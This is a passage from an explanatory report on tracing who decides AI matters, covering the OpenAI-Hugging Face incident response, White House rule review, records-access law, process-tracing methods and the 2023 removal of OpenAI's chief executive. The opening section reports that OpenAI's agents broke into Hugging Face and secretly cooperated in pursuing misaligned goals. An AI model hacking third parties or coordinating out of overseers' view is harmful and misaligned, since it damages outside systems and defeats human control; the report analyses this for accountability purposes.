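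The United Nations' scientific panel on AI also examined the incident. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who cite the panel's brief, are broadly right about the delay from May to July but leave out how much the responders had already worked out in June. The brief also only weakly confirms who knew what. It draws on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and on an investigation by METR, a research group that tests advanced models, according to the panel's summary page, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

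**The published evidence supports a failure to pass information on, but does not establish that anyone controlled it.** Establishing control would require evidence that someone understood the significance of the traffic and chose to keep it from the leaders, or had arranged for such reports not to reach them. No such evidence has come out. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel treats overlooked cybersecurity basics as the immediate lesson, which fits carelessness better than concealment. OpenAI conceded that early signals could have prompted a faster response, as Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.

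The way OpenAI classified the problem probably contributed. The company writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the break-in primarily as a security issue. Security staff look for holes and close them, which they did quickly in early July. Agents that secretly cooperate also concern researchers who study why models pursue the wrong goals, but those researchers may not hear about an event filed under security. Whoever classifies an incident can therefore determine who learns of it, even without meaning to hide anything.

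Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which is a serious limitation. The company's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), mentions the sighting in May, but its timeline skips from 26 June to 4 July and omits the on-call advice. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI invited METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to investigate, but asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* adds that the researchers had only a few days in the company's offices.

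That week covers the attack, so it was a reasonable place to start, but it excludes the May sighting, the June advice and the 5 July response. Whatever its reasons, OpenAI exercised a kind of agenda control over the inquiry by choosing the dates, and the outside researchers could not establish who had known what before the attack.

Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) report in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* that two employees emailed a warning to senior executives months before the attack because they thought OpenAI was monitoring its tests too loosely. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The reporters saw the messages, so this is stronger than hearsay. But the warning concerned monitoring in general, so it doesn't establish that the executives knew about the message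 board. If the report is accurate, the executives chose speed after hearing a relevant objection, so ignorance explains only part of what happened.

Official investigators may be able to find out more. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, and argues that these should examine management's decisions as well as the agents' behaviour. Investigators could usefully ask for the on-call log for 27 June and any messages from the team that saw the traffic in May.

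### Clearing drafts through the White House

American agencies generally have to send important draft rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, before publishing them. The basic procedure comes from Executive Order 12866, which Bill Clinton signed in 1993. It covers, among others, rules with an annual economic effect of at least $100 million and rules that raise novel legal or policy issues, as rules on AI often would.

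OIRA circulates the draft to other departments and White House offices, collects their objections and negotiates changes with the agency. The review can normally take up to 90 days, or longer if extended. OIRA can then clear the draft or return it for reconsideration, and the agency normally can't publish until the review ends. In February 2025 Trump extended the process to independent commissions, including the Federal Trade Commission.

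The agency head still formally decides, because Congress gave the agency that power and Clinton's order leaves it in place. But an agency head whom the president can dismiss will rarely publish a rule that the White House has refused to clear, so OIRA has something close to a veto.

Former officials disagree about how OIRA uses this position. Cass Sunstein, who ran it under Barack Obama, argued in *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs: Myths and Realities* (2013) that it mainly gathers knowledge from across the government, and that many of the objections come from other departments. Lisa Heinzerling, who headed the Environmental Protection Agency's policy office in the same administration, described in *Inside EPA* (2014) drafts that stayed at OIRA far beyond the time limits, with no clear account of who was holding them up. Both were defending the offices they had worked for.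 On both accounts, the agency's signature is poor evidence of who decided a rule's content.

Clinton's order requires agencies to identify the changes they made at OIRA's request, so outsiders can check them. But in 2003 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that OIRA didn't apply the disclosure rules to informal bargaining before an agency submitted its draft, when OIRA's influence could be greatest.

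Some of the strongest AI decisions probably bypass this review. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic was an instruction to one company, not a published rule, so the review presumably didn't apply.

#### The December 2025 order on state AI laws

Consultation is a weaker arrangement, in which an official must hear somebody's views but needn't follow them. In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that he considered too burdensome. The text, published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives a role to the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, then David Sacks, in six clauses. Five require consultation with the adviser, and the sixth makes the adviser a joint author:

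| Section | Who acts, and on what | The adviser's role |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A Justice Department task force, on lawsuits against state laws | Consulted "from time to time", with three other White House officials |
| 4 | The Commerce Secretary, on a list of "onerous" state laws | Consulted, with the same three officials |
| 5(b) | Federal agencies, on conditions for grants to states | Consulted; no one else named |
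| 6 | The chair of the Federal Communications Commission, on a national reporting standard for AI models | Consulted; no one else named |
| 7 | The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, on state laws that require changes to AI models' truthful outputs | Consulted; no one else named |
| 8(a) | The adviser and the president's science adviser, on a proposed federal law | Joint drafter |

None of the five consultation clauses gives the adviser a veto. An agency head who consults the adviser and then disagrees has complied, and section 9 leaves the agencies' legal authority intact. The order also does not create any White House review of rules.

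The clauses could still give the adviser considerable real authority. Three of them name no other official whose advice an agency could weigh against the adviser's. Section 4 also affects funding, because states on the Commerce Secretary's list lose access to some federal broadband money under section 5(a), as far as the law allows. Section 5(a) does not mention the adviser, but by influencing the list, the adviser would also influence which states lose the money.

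Joint drafting gives the adviser the clearest agenda control, since the two drafters choose what to put in front of the president. They must leave some kinds of state law alone, including child safety protections and "other topics as shall be determined". The order does not identify who determines those topics, so the drafters presumably decide first. Their control weakens once a bill reaches Congress. Congress can amend or ignore the bill, so it doesn't resemble the committee in Romer and Rosenthal's model.

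Consultation has become clearance if agencies wait for the adviser's agreement before acting. Good evidence would include emails asking whether the adviser has "signed off" and drafts left untouched until the adviser replies. It would also help to know whom the agencies consulted after Sacks left the post in March 2026.

### Running out of time

Aghion and Tirole include urgency among the conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority, because a superior in a hurry has less time to learn the facts. If a short deadline cuts the superior's chance of learning them (*E*) from 0.3 to 0.1, and the subordinate's chance (*e*) stays at 0.8, the subordinate's chance of settling the matter rises from 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

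A deadline helps whoever prefers the default outcome. If a release goes ahead unless a committee objects within 48 hours, the short deadline helps the product team. Short deadlines can also help safety. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for checking critical security alerts does this because the default there is to pause the activity.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for evaluations that had taken months. Its sources blamed competition, while OpenAI credited more efficient, partly automated testing. Emails described by Frenkel and colleagues suggest similar pressure a year later. Neither report establishes that anyone shortened a review to weaken the reviewers, and competition would produce the same timetable.

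Records usually give the date of a deadline but not the reason for it. Reviewers who ran out of time may write nothing, and their silence then looks like agreement. An investigator can check how long reviewers had between receiving the papers and the decision, and compare that with earlier releases. It is more telling if the company moved the date for other reasons, because a company that postponed a launch by two weeks to fix its pricing could probably have postponed it for a safety test.

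### Proposals that nobody makes

People also drop proposals because they expect a refusal. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions in the 1930s. In the testing example, the head of product never asks for one week of testing because she knows the committee would refuse. The committee's power to refuse has lengthened testing from one week to two, even though its minutes contain no refusal.

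The same reasoning can stop people who want more testing from asking for it. Suppose a tester needs three days to prepare a request for an extra test, and she values approval as much as 20 days of her own work. Asking is worthwhile only if the chance of approval is above 3/20, or 15%. If the chief executive has been approving one request in ten, testers will stop asking. The chief executive will then have no requests to refuse, and her recent record will look the same as that of an executive whose staff are satisfied with the testing.

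Fear of losing their jobs can discourage employees from asking questions. In 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had raised concerns about model designs that could be harder to understand or control, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The company said it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for speaking out. The researchers dispute that and said they never received a written explanation of what they allegedly mishandled. Colleagues may now keep objections to themselves if they believe the researchers' account, though there is no public evidence of this.

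Some of the researchers had also set their messages with an outside safety researcher to delete automatically. People have good reasons to do this, but informal messages are often the only record of an abandoned idea. Without them, an investigator has to rely on early drafts and people's memories, or compare many decisions to see whether staff stopped making some kinds of request. Even if they did stop, it may have been because the tests were no longer useful.

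## Collecting records and accounts, and judging their worth

Records are usually better evidence of who made a decision than accounts are, because people write most records before they know the decision will be disputed. But staff also write memos to protect themselves, and some of the most important conversations leave no record. An investigator therefore needs both, and needs to know what each source can establish. For example, a visitor log can show that a company's chief executive was in a government building on a given day, but only notes or an account can show what she asked for.

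### Government sources

| Source | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published orders and delegations | Which post had the authority, and from what date | Whether the holder used it |
| Calendars | Who planned to meet whom | Whether they met, and what they decided |
| Visitor logs | Who entered a building, and often whom they came to see | What they discussed; phone calls |
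| Ethics waivers | Which subjects an official could work on despite a financial interest | Whether the official decided or only advised |
| Inspector-general and legislative reports | What auditors found in internal files and interviews | Whatever the auditors didn't get to see |
| Freedom-of-information releases | Drafts, emails and approvals in their original wording | Redacted passages and unwritten conversations |

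Ethics waivers are easy to overlook. Section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code bars federal officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in matters that affect their own finances, unless they get a waiver. David Sacks had waivers when he was the White House's AI adviser, and he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public (2025). The waivers are good evidence that the White House expected Sacks to work on policy affecting such companies. They don't show that he decided anything, because giving advice also counts as taking part under the statute.

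A waiver's factual claims may also be hard to check. The public couldn't verify one of Sacks's waivers because his financial disclosure wasn't public, according to a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics scholar, said his were "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous, objective analysis.

Auditors can see more than outsiders, but they depend on agencies for access. The Government Accountability Office's (GAO) *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies 94 federal requirements on AI and is a useful starting point for a chart of formal duties. GAO's auditors had less success with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the White House unit once led by Elon Musk that cut federal jobs and contracts. KSL's *Supreme Court to hear Trump's fight with watchdog group over DOGE* says that in September 2026 federal auditors reported having received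 too little information to assure Congress that agencies' data had been safe while DOGE had access to it.

### Company sources

| Source | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Framework change logs and old versions | Which words changed, and when | Who asked for the change |
| System cards (the reports on tests and safeguards that come out with a model) | Which tests the company reports, with what results | Tests it left out; who judged the results good enough |
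| Securities filings | Directors, board committees, voting power and the departure of top executives | Who approves a particular release |
| Court exhibits | Emails, messages and minutes that a party had to hand over | Whatever the lawyers chose not to file |
| Incident reports | What staff noticed and did, in order | Events outside the dates that the company chose to cover |
| Reports under California's SB 53 | The company's stated governance rules and risk assessments | Most incident reports, which stay confidential |
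| Whistleblower disclosures | Internal documents and first-hand accounts | Context the whistleblower never saw |

SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their internal governance, and to explain any material change to it within 30 days. They must also publish a report with each new model. If they redact these documents, they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can. They must also keep the full text for five years, so a court could still obtain it.

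Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally. The law exempts these reports and summaries from public-records requests, so outsiders will mostly have to rely on the office's anonymised annual summaries, which begin in 2027.

The law protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It doesn't protect them for talking to journalists. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel and brief their officers and directors on the reports every quarter. Those briefings could be valuable evidence because they give a date by which the directors had heard of a problem.

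A whistleblower's disclosure usually combines records with a personal account, and the two need to be judged separately. A leaked test report may be genuine even if the employee who leaked it is wrong about who ignored it.

### Why the president's advisers are hard to reach

Under the Freedom of Information Act of 1966, the main American access law, anyone can request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. The Act doesn't cover Congress, the courts, private businesses or the president's advisory offices, according to the *Department of Justice Freedom of Information Act Reference Guide*. A researcher can't use it to demand OpenAI's files, but can request an email that OpenAI sent to the Commerce Department, because that email is an agency record.

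The exclusion of presidential advisers comes from the courts. The Act covers any "establishment in the executive branch", including the Executive Office of the President, as quoted in a Supreme Court brief by the watchdog group CREW (2026). But in *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee* (1980), the Supreme Court excluded the president's immediate staff and units whose sole function is to advise and assist him. A unit in the Executive Office is covered only if it has substantial authority independent of the president. The Office of Management and Budget has such authority, so requests to it can succeed.

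The Super Intelligence Force is probably outside the Act. In *Meyer v. Bush* (1993), the federal appeals court in Washington excluded a task force of senior officials under the vice president because it had no independent authority. Clayton's group also seems to lack independent authority.

The courts' test for whether the Act covers an office depends much more on formal authority than on real authority. In 2025 the Supreme Court held that coverage "cannot turn on the entity's ability to persuade", as quoted by the D.C. Circuit (2025). An adviser whose proposals every agency head accepts can therefore have real authority while her office stays outside the Act. As a result, public access to records is weakest where a chart of formal rights is most likely to mislead.

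#### The DOGE case

Lawyers are still arguing about where advice ends, and CREW's lawsuit for DOGE's records is the leading example. In March 2025 Judge Christopher Cooper found that DOGE probably had enough independent authority to fall under the Act. He relied on three kinds of evidence, as the Justice Department's *Citizens for Resp. & Ethics in Wash. v. U.S. DOGE Serv* (2025) recounts:

- **Orders.** One presidential order let DOGE's team leaders keep vacant career posts unfilled unless the agency head overruled them.
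- **Public statements.** Musk took credit for dismantling the foreign aid agency, USAID.
- **Actions.** DOGE claimed to have cancelled contracts across the government, and it reportedly obtained sensitive data over officials' objections.

Cooper acknowledged that much of this came from news reports, but he gave weight to DOGE's failure to contest them. His method also suits investigators, although a boast by Musk is better evidence of how he saw his role than of who signed a cancellation. The government maintains that DOGE only gave advice. The Supreme Court agreed on 13 October 2026 to hear the dispute, with arguments likely in early 2027, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court takes up dispute over watchdog group's bid to access DOGE*.

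#### How a decision leaves public view

Suppose an official at the Commerce Department writes a memo in October 2026 recommending restrictions on a model. Her memo is an agency record, which the Federal Records Act requires the department to preserve. A journalist can request it the next day, though the department may withhold it or take years to answer. (Export-control files can be harder to get, because a separate statute keeps much licensing information confidential.)

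If a White House adviser writes the same memo for the president, the Presidential Records Act of 1978 covers it. The public can request such records only from five years after the president leaves office, which for Trump's current term means January 2034. A president can restrict confidential advice for up to 12 years after leaving, in this case until 2041. The Commerce Secretary might sign an identical letter to the company in either case, but if the memo came from the White House, the reasons for the letter could stay hidden for more than a decade.

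Trump's administration has also challenged the duty to keep these records. In April 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the 1978 Act was unconstitutional, arguing among other things that Congress cannot preserve presidential records merely for posterity. Judge John Bates disagreed in May and ordered White House staff to comply with the Act. Polantz and Sneed (2026) reported in *Judge halts White House’s rollback of presidential records-retention policies* that he placed no restrictions directly on Trump or the vice president.

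The administration told the appeals court that record-keeping burdens the White House and could discourage frank advice, according to KJZZ's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026). Frank advice is a serious concern, but the Act already protects it by delaying access for years. *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the appeals judges questioned the government's lawyer closely on 16 October. They don't appear to have ruled by early December.

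An agency can claim the privilege for communications with the president even over a memo of its own. The Justice Department holds a legal memo, reportedly by Pam Bondi, then the attorney general, on whether Trump could accept a jet from Qatar. In November 2026 the department refused to release any of it, citing that privilege among other grounds, according to CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege*. An anonymous White House official called this standard for cabinet secretaries' memos to the president, as quoted in Business Standard's *Trump admin invokes privilege to withhold Qatari Air Force One memo* (2026).

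In 2004 the appeals court in Washington held that this privilege doesn't cover internal agency documents that never reach the president's office. An investigator should therefore request the drafts and staff comments as well as the final memo. The agency can still try to withhold them under the exemption for internal deliberations, but that exemption normally doesn't protect purely factual passages.

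Asking for the agency's side of a correspondence also helps. In December 2020, the watchdog group American Oversight asked many agencies for their senior officials' communications with the White House, according to a court declaration by Marx (2026). An investigator studying the Super Intelligence Force could send similar requests to the Federal Trade Commission and the other agencies whose heads are members.

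Delay is a serious obstacle even when the White House isn't involved. A researcher at the Cato Institute requested a Justice Department analysis of digital currency law in November 2022. The department refused in 2025, and his lawsuit was dismissed in 2026, according to the Cato Institute's *Why Is President Trump’s DOJ Protecting Biden’s CBDC Plan?* (2026). An investigator should send requests early and limit each one to a named office, a subject and a period of a few weeks.

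### The missing list of chief AI officers

Outsiders can have trouble finding out even who oversees AI in ordinary agencies. Since the Biden administration, federal agencies have had to appoint a chief AI officer, who oversees the agency's own use of AI and doesn't regulate AI companies. The Biden administration published a list of these officers on AI.gov, but by 2025 the list was no longer public. Reporters could identify only 17 of roughly two dozen officers, according to FedScoop's *Here are the agency officials leading AI deployment under Trump*. The Justice and Interior departments declined to name theirs, and four other agencies didn't respond.

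The position had improved only slightly by October 2026. *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*, a list the trade publication GovCIO updated on 19 October, marks six posts as "Unknown". They are at the departments of Energy, Homeland Security, Housing and Justice, the Social Security Administration, and the cybersecurity agency within Homeland Security. The official page, the CAIO Council's *Leadership & Members*, listed 21 member agencies in July but named only the council's chair.

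A missing name may mean that a post is vacant, so it doesn't establish that anyone is hiding a decision-maker. Homeland Security's officer left in August, and Social Security's head of AI announced his departure in October. The Justice Department's missing name is harder to explain this way, because the department refused to give one in 2025 and GovCIO still couldn't find one a year later.

Individual entries can also conflict. The Interior Department's compliance plan lists Jay McMaster as its chief AI officer, but his LinkedIn profile gives him a different title from February 2026. An investigator should record the date of each source and save a copy of the page. Writing down the search method, as Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance* (2025) did for these officers, also helps someone else repeat the search.

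### Testing an account

Knowing that someone is honest, or has a strong motive to lie, does not settle whether their account of a decision is accurate. Suppose the invented company's model goes on sale on 1 March and customers misuse it. In July the head of testing, whom the company dismissed in June, writes to the state attorney general: "I told the chief executive on 26 February that we needed two more weeks. She said the date was fixed." In November the head of product tells a newspaper: "We all met on 27 February, and nobody objected to the date."

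| Question | Head of testing | Head of product |
|---|---|---|
| Was the speaker present? | Yes, alone with the chief executive | Yes, by video, for the first 20 minutes |
| What does the speaker gain? | Support for a claim of unfair dismissal | Protection from blame for the launch |
| When did the speaker give the account? | Five months later, after her dismissal | Nearly nine months later, after the misuse |
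| Do other accounts derive from it? | An engineer agrees, but heard it from her | Two colleagues agree, using the company's prepared answers |
| Does a record made at the time agree? | Her draft report of 25 February asks for two more weeks | The minutes of 27 February contain no objection |

Both statements can be true, since one concerns a private conversation and the other a meeting the next day. The draft report is the best evidence here because the head of testing wrote it before she had a dismissal to contest. It supports her claim that she wanted more time, but not her claim that she told the chief executive. The engineer and the two colleagues add no evidence by repeating the story.

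The investigator should ask the chief executive about 26 February and find out who took the minutes. If the final report no longer asks for two weeks, its editing history may identify who removed the request. Both speakers have something to gain, which is a reason to look for more evidence rather than to reject either account. (Expressing the remaining doubt as a probability takes a fuller reconstruction of the decision.)

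It can be hard to tell when several accounts come from one person. Ilya Sutskever, one of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, had prepared a 52-page memo against him. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever testified that most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the company's technology chief. A director who read the memo and then spoke to Murati might have counted them as two sources when they were largely one. The screenshots could still be genuine, but Murati had selected them.

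Leaks to the press raise the same difficulty, because someone who wants to damage a rival can do it with authentic messages. An investigator should ask for the whole conversation and find out who else had access to it.

### When people or records are silent

Former employees may be silent because a contract requires it. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, which banned them from criticising the company. Under its exit documents, people who refused could lose their vested shares. After Vox reported this, OpenAI said it would not enforce the terms and released former employees from them. Silence from someone who left before then is weak evidence that they were satisfied. An employee who risks money to speak is probably sincere, but can still be wrong about who made a decision.

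Legal privilege protects a client's confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice, but not the underlying facts. A witness may refuse to describe the advice she got about a release but still have to testify that she approved it. When an agency withholds documents in a freedom-of-information lawsuit, it normally has to give the court a list of them with each one's date, author and recipient. That list can show who wrote to whom before a decision, even if the documents stay secret.

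Disappearing messages leave far fewer records to examine. DOGE employees acknowledged using Signal, an app that can delete messages automatically, and Cooper ordered DOGE to preserve its records. DRG News (2026) reports that since 26 May 2026, Bates's order has required White House staff to copy official messages sent by text or disappearing chat to an official account. A gap in White House records after that date is therefore more suspicious than an earlier one.

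A missing record is evidence only if somebody would normally have made it, it would normally have survived, and the search covered the right place. In federal courts, a judge can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable to a party only if that party meant to deprive the other side of it. An outsider isn't conducting a trial and can draw weaker conclusions from less proof of intent, but records are often missing through carelessness.

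The quality of the explanation for a missing record also matters. The European Commission refused a New York Times journalist's request for text messages between its president, Ursula von der Leyen, and the head of Pfizer, saying it held none. In May 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the refusal because the Commission had not plausibly explained why it couldn't find the messages. The court did not establish what they contained.

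If OpenAI has no recommendation from its Safety Advisory Group on file for a release, leadership may have acted without the group, but staff may also have misfiled the document, or the company's Preparedness Framework may not have covered the model. If the files contain recommendations for eleven similar releases but not for a twelfth, misfiling is a less likely explanation, and the investigator should ask who approved the twelfth and what they had read.

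## Reconstructing who made a single decision

After collecting records and accounts, an investigator still has to determine which explanation of the decision the evidence supports. One method, which political scientists call process tracing, is to state rival explanations of a single event, work out what traces each would have left, and look for those traces.

It helps to start with a narrow question that somebody could answer, such as "Who chose 1 March as the release date?" "Who controls releases?" covers too many events. In the invented company, the head of product wrote the memo proposing 1 March and the chief executive approved it. The head of product may have chosen the date herself, or the chief executive may have chosen it and told her to propose it.

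The procedure has five steps:

1. Write down the rival explanations, including at least one that seems unlikely.
2. List what evidence each would lead one to expect, before looking at more of it.
3. Build a dated sequence, marking the entries that rest only on somebody's account.
4. Test each explanation against the sequence.
5. State how sure one is, and what evidence would change that.

People tend to skip the second step, but it is probably the most important, because someone who already believes a story can make almost any document fit it.

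### Four tests

Stephen Van Evera set out four tests of an explanation in his *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997). They differ in how much an investigator learns from finding a piece of evidence and from failing to find it. In the table, the explanation being tested is that the chief executive chose the date.

| Test | Evidence to look for | If it turns up | If it doesn't |
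|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | She had pushed for early launches before | Slight support | Slight doubt |
| Hoop | She knew the date before the memo reached her | The explanation survives, but so may its rivals | Near elimination |
| Smoking gun | A week before the memo, she wrote to the head of product: "It has to be 1 March" | Strong support | Slight doubt, since she could have phoned |
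| Doubly decisive | A complete message thread in which the head of product asks for 15 March and she changes it to 1 March | Strong support, and elimination of the rival | Elimination, if the complete thread has the head of product choosing the date |

Andrew Bennett writes in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014* that passing a hoop test is necessary for an explanation and passing a smoking-gun test is sufficient. In practice, necessity and sufficiency are matters of degree. If half the chief executive's messages from February are missing, the lack of any sign that she knew the date is only weak, "straw in the wind" evidence. Doubly decisive evidence is the best kind, but evaluators rarely have it, according to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods.

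Rival explanations can also both be true, a point that David Collier's *2019 Addendum* to his article on process tracing credits to Zaks (2017). The chief executive and the head of product may each have wanted 1 March for her own reasons. Evidence for one explanation then does little to weaken the other, and it is more useful to ask what would have happened if either woman had objected.

### The arithmetic of doubt

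The tests draw on Bayesian logic, which gives a rule for updating a probability. The investigator divides the probability of the evidence if an explanation is true by its probability if the rival explanation is true, then multiplies the odds on the first explanation by the result.

Suppose the investigator starts with even odds, 1 to 1, that the chief executive rather than the head of product chose the date. She then finds a memo in which an assistant describes the date as coming "from upstairs". She judges that such a memo is four times as likely if the chief executive chose the date as if the head of product did. The odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

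Next, an engineer recalls hearing the chief executive set the date at a meeting that the assistant did not attend. If this account is twice as likely under the same explanation as under the alternative, the odds become 8 to 1, and the probability is 8/9, or about 89%. But if the engineer is only repeating the memo, she would give the same account whoever chose the date, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 80%.

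The same rule explains why hoop and smoking-gun tests behave so differently. Starting again from even odds, with invented chances:

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the explanation is true | Chance if the rival is true | Probability if it turns up | Probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 98% | 50% | 66% | 4% |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

The ratios are judgments, so it is worth trying others. If the memo is only twice as likely under the explanation as under the alternative, the memo and an independent account together give 80% instead of 89%. The calculation also assumes that exactly one of the two explanations is true. It is mainly useful for making an investigator state how much weight she gives each item and for keeping her from counting the same item twice.

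### The removal of OpenAI's chief executive

OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023 and agreed to rehire him on 21 November. Each decision needs its own reconstruction. The board had formal authority over both, because it could hire and dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's staff and its largest investor, Microsoft, had no vote.

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
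| By November 2022 | Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, a director, is thinking about removing Altman | His testimony |
| Uncertain | Independent directors ask Sutskever for written evidence | His testimony |
| 17 November 2023 | The other directors remove Altman and make technology chief Mira Murati interim chief executive | The board's statement |
| 19 November | The board replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch | Press reports |
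| 20 November | Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offers jobs to Altman and to staff who follow him; most staff threaten to leave | Nadella's public offer; the staff's letter |
| 21 November | The board agrees to rehire Altman | OpenAI's announcement |
| 8 December | A committee of the new board hires the law firm WilmerHale to review the events | OpenAI's summary of the review |

The board wrote in a statement published by OpenAI (2023) that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". The four directors left to make that judgment were Sutskever and three independent members, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

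One rival explanation is that Microsoft was behind the removal. If it was, it should have known in advance, which makes advance knowledge a hoop test. WilmerHale found that the board gave key stakeholders no advance notice, according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024. O'Brien (2023) reported that Microsoft said on the day of the removal that it remained committed to Murati and her team. That statement fits a company reacting to the news better than one that had planned the removal.

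Alternatively, the independent directors may merely have approved what Sutskever and Murati had decided. Sutskever confirmed at a trial in May 2026 that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had discussed it with Murati "for a long time" (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). He sent his memo, which relied heavily on her screenshots, only to the three independent directors, using a disappearing email. He testified in his deposition that Altman would otherwise "find a way to make [the discussions] disappear".

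But Sutskever also testified that the independent directors had asked for the memo, most likely through D'Angelo. Murati testified that she wanted Altman to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Neither fact fits well with directors who simply signed what the two executives wanted. Murati strongly influenced what the directors knew, but the directors seem to have made the decision themselves. **The evidence is strong enough to put the probability that the board had real authority over the removal above 90%.**

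#### Why the directors acted

The board described its process as a "deliberative review". WilmerHale found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. These descriptions may be compatible, since the directors could have talked among themselves at length without investigating much.

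WilmerHale also attributed the removal to a loss of trust and found that it did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, repeated this to reporters, according to OODA Loop (2024).

Toner and McCauley responded that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", as quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman* (2024). Two months later, according to Fortune (2024), Toner alleged that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. She added that the board had no warning of ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time of the launch, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication.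 Zilis has close ties to Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, but as a director she did not need to rely on Toner's account.

The review and the former directors' complaint conflict less than they appear to. Directors can lose trust in a chief executive because he misdescribes safety checks, even if they don't believe any product is dangerous. For decision rights, this complaint may be more serious than one about a dangerous product, because directors who rely on the chief executive to tell them which checks took place can't supervise those checks.

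WilmerHale had better access than any outsider, reviewing more than 30,000 documents and conducting dozens of interviews. But it worked for a committee of the board that had replaced Toner and McCauley. OpenAI published only a summary, so readers can't see how the lawyers weighed the two women's evidence about safety.

### The chief executive's return

The board also signed the agreement to rehire Altman, but here the signature is a much poorer guide. Each of four explanations would lead an investigator to expect something different:

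| Explanation | Evidence one would expect | Evidence found |
|---|---|---|
| The directors changed their minds about Altman | New facts in his favour before 21 November | The review began after his return; Toner and McCauley remained critical |
| Altman controlled the outcome | A return on his own terms | He regained his job at once, but his board seat only in March 2024 |
| Staff forced the board's hand | A threat before the reversal, with demands close to the final terms | A letter of 20 November demanding his return and the directors' resignation |
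| Microsoft forced the board's hand | Pressure before the reversal | Nadella's job offer, three days after Microsoft had publicly backed Murati |

Sutskever changed his mind. He signed the staff's letter, publicly regretted his part in the removal and voted to bring Altman back. But that explanation does not fit the board as a whole. Reuters reported, citing Sutskever's testimony, that the remaining directors met Anthropic during the crisis to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Directors who had come to think Altman should return would have had little reason to hold that meeting.

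Shear, the new chief executive, added to the pressure by threatening to resign unless the board produced evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to DeepLearning.AI's *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Altman seems to have had less control. During the crisis, he and Murati exchanged texts that described his prospects of staying on as "Directionally very bad", as quoted in Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. The texts are only weak evidence, because he may have been encouraging staff and investors in conversations that left no record.

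More than 700 of about 770 employees backed the staff's threat by signing the letter. Executives also told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. According to Sutskever's deposition, Toner answered that letting this happen could be consistent with OpenAI's mission, while Sutskever thought it definitely would not be. Employees also had money at stake, since investors were about to buy some of their shares at a high price.

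Microsoft's offer made employees' threat to leave more credible by giving them all the same place to go. Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman* reports Murati's testimony that she had also feared losing researchers to Google DeepMind and Musk's xAI, and that rallying staff around Microsoft and Salesforce was part of her plan to hold the company together. Some employees would therefore probably have left even without Microsoft's offer, but perhaps too few to threaten the company's survival.

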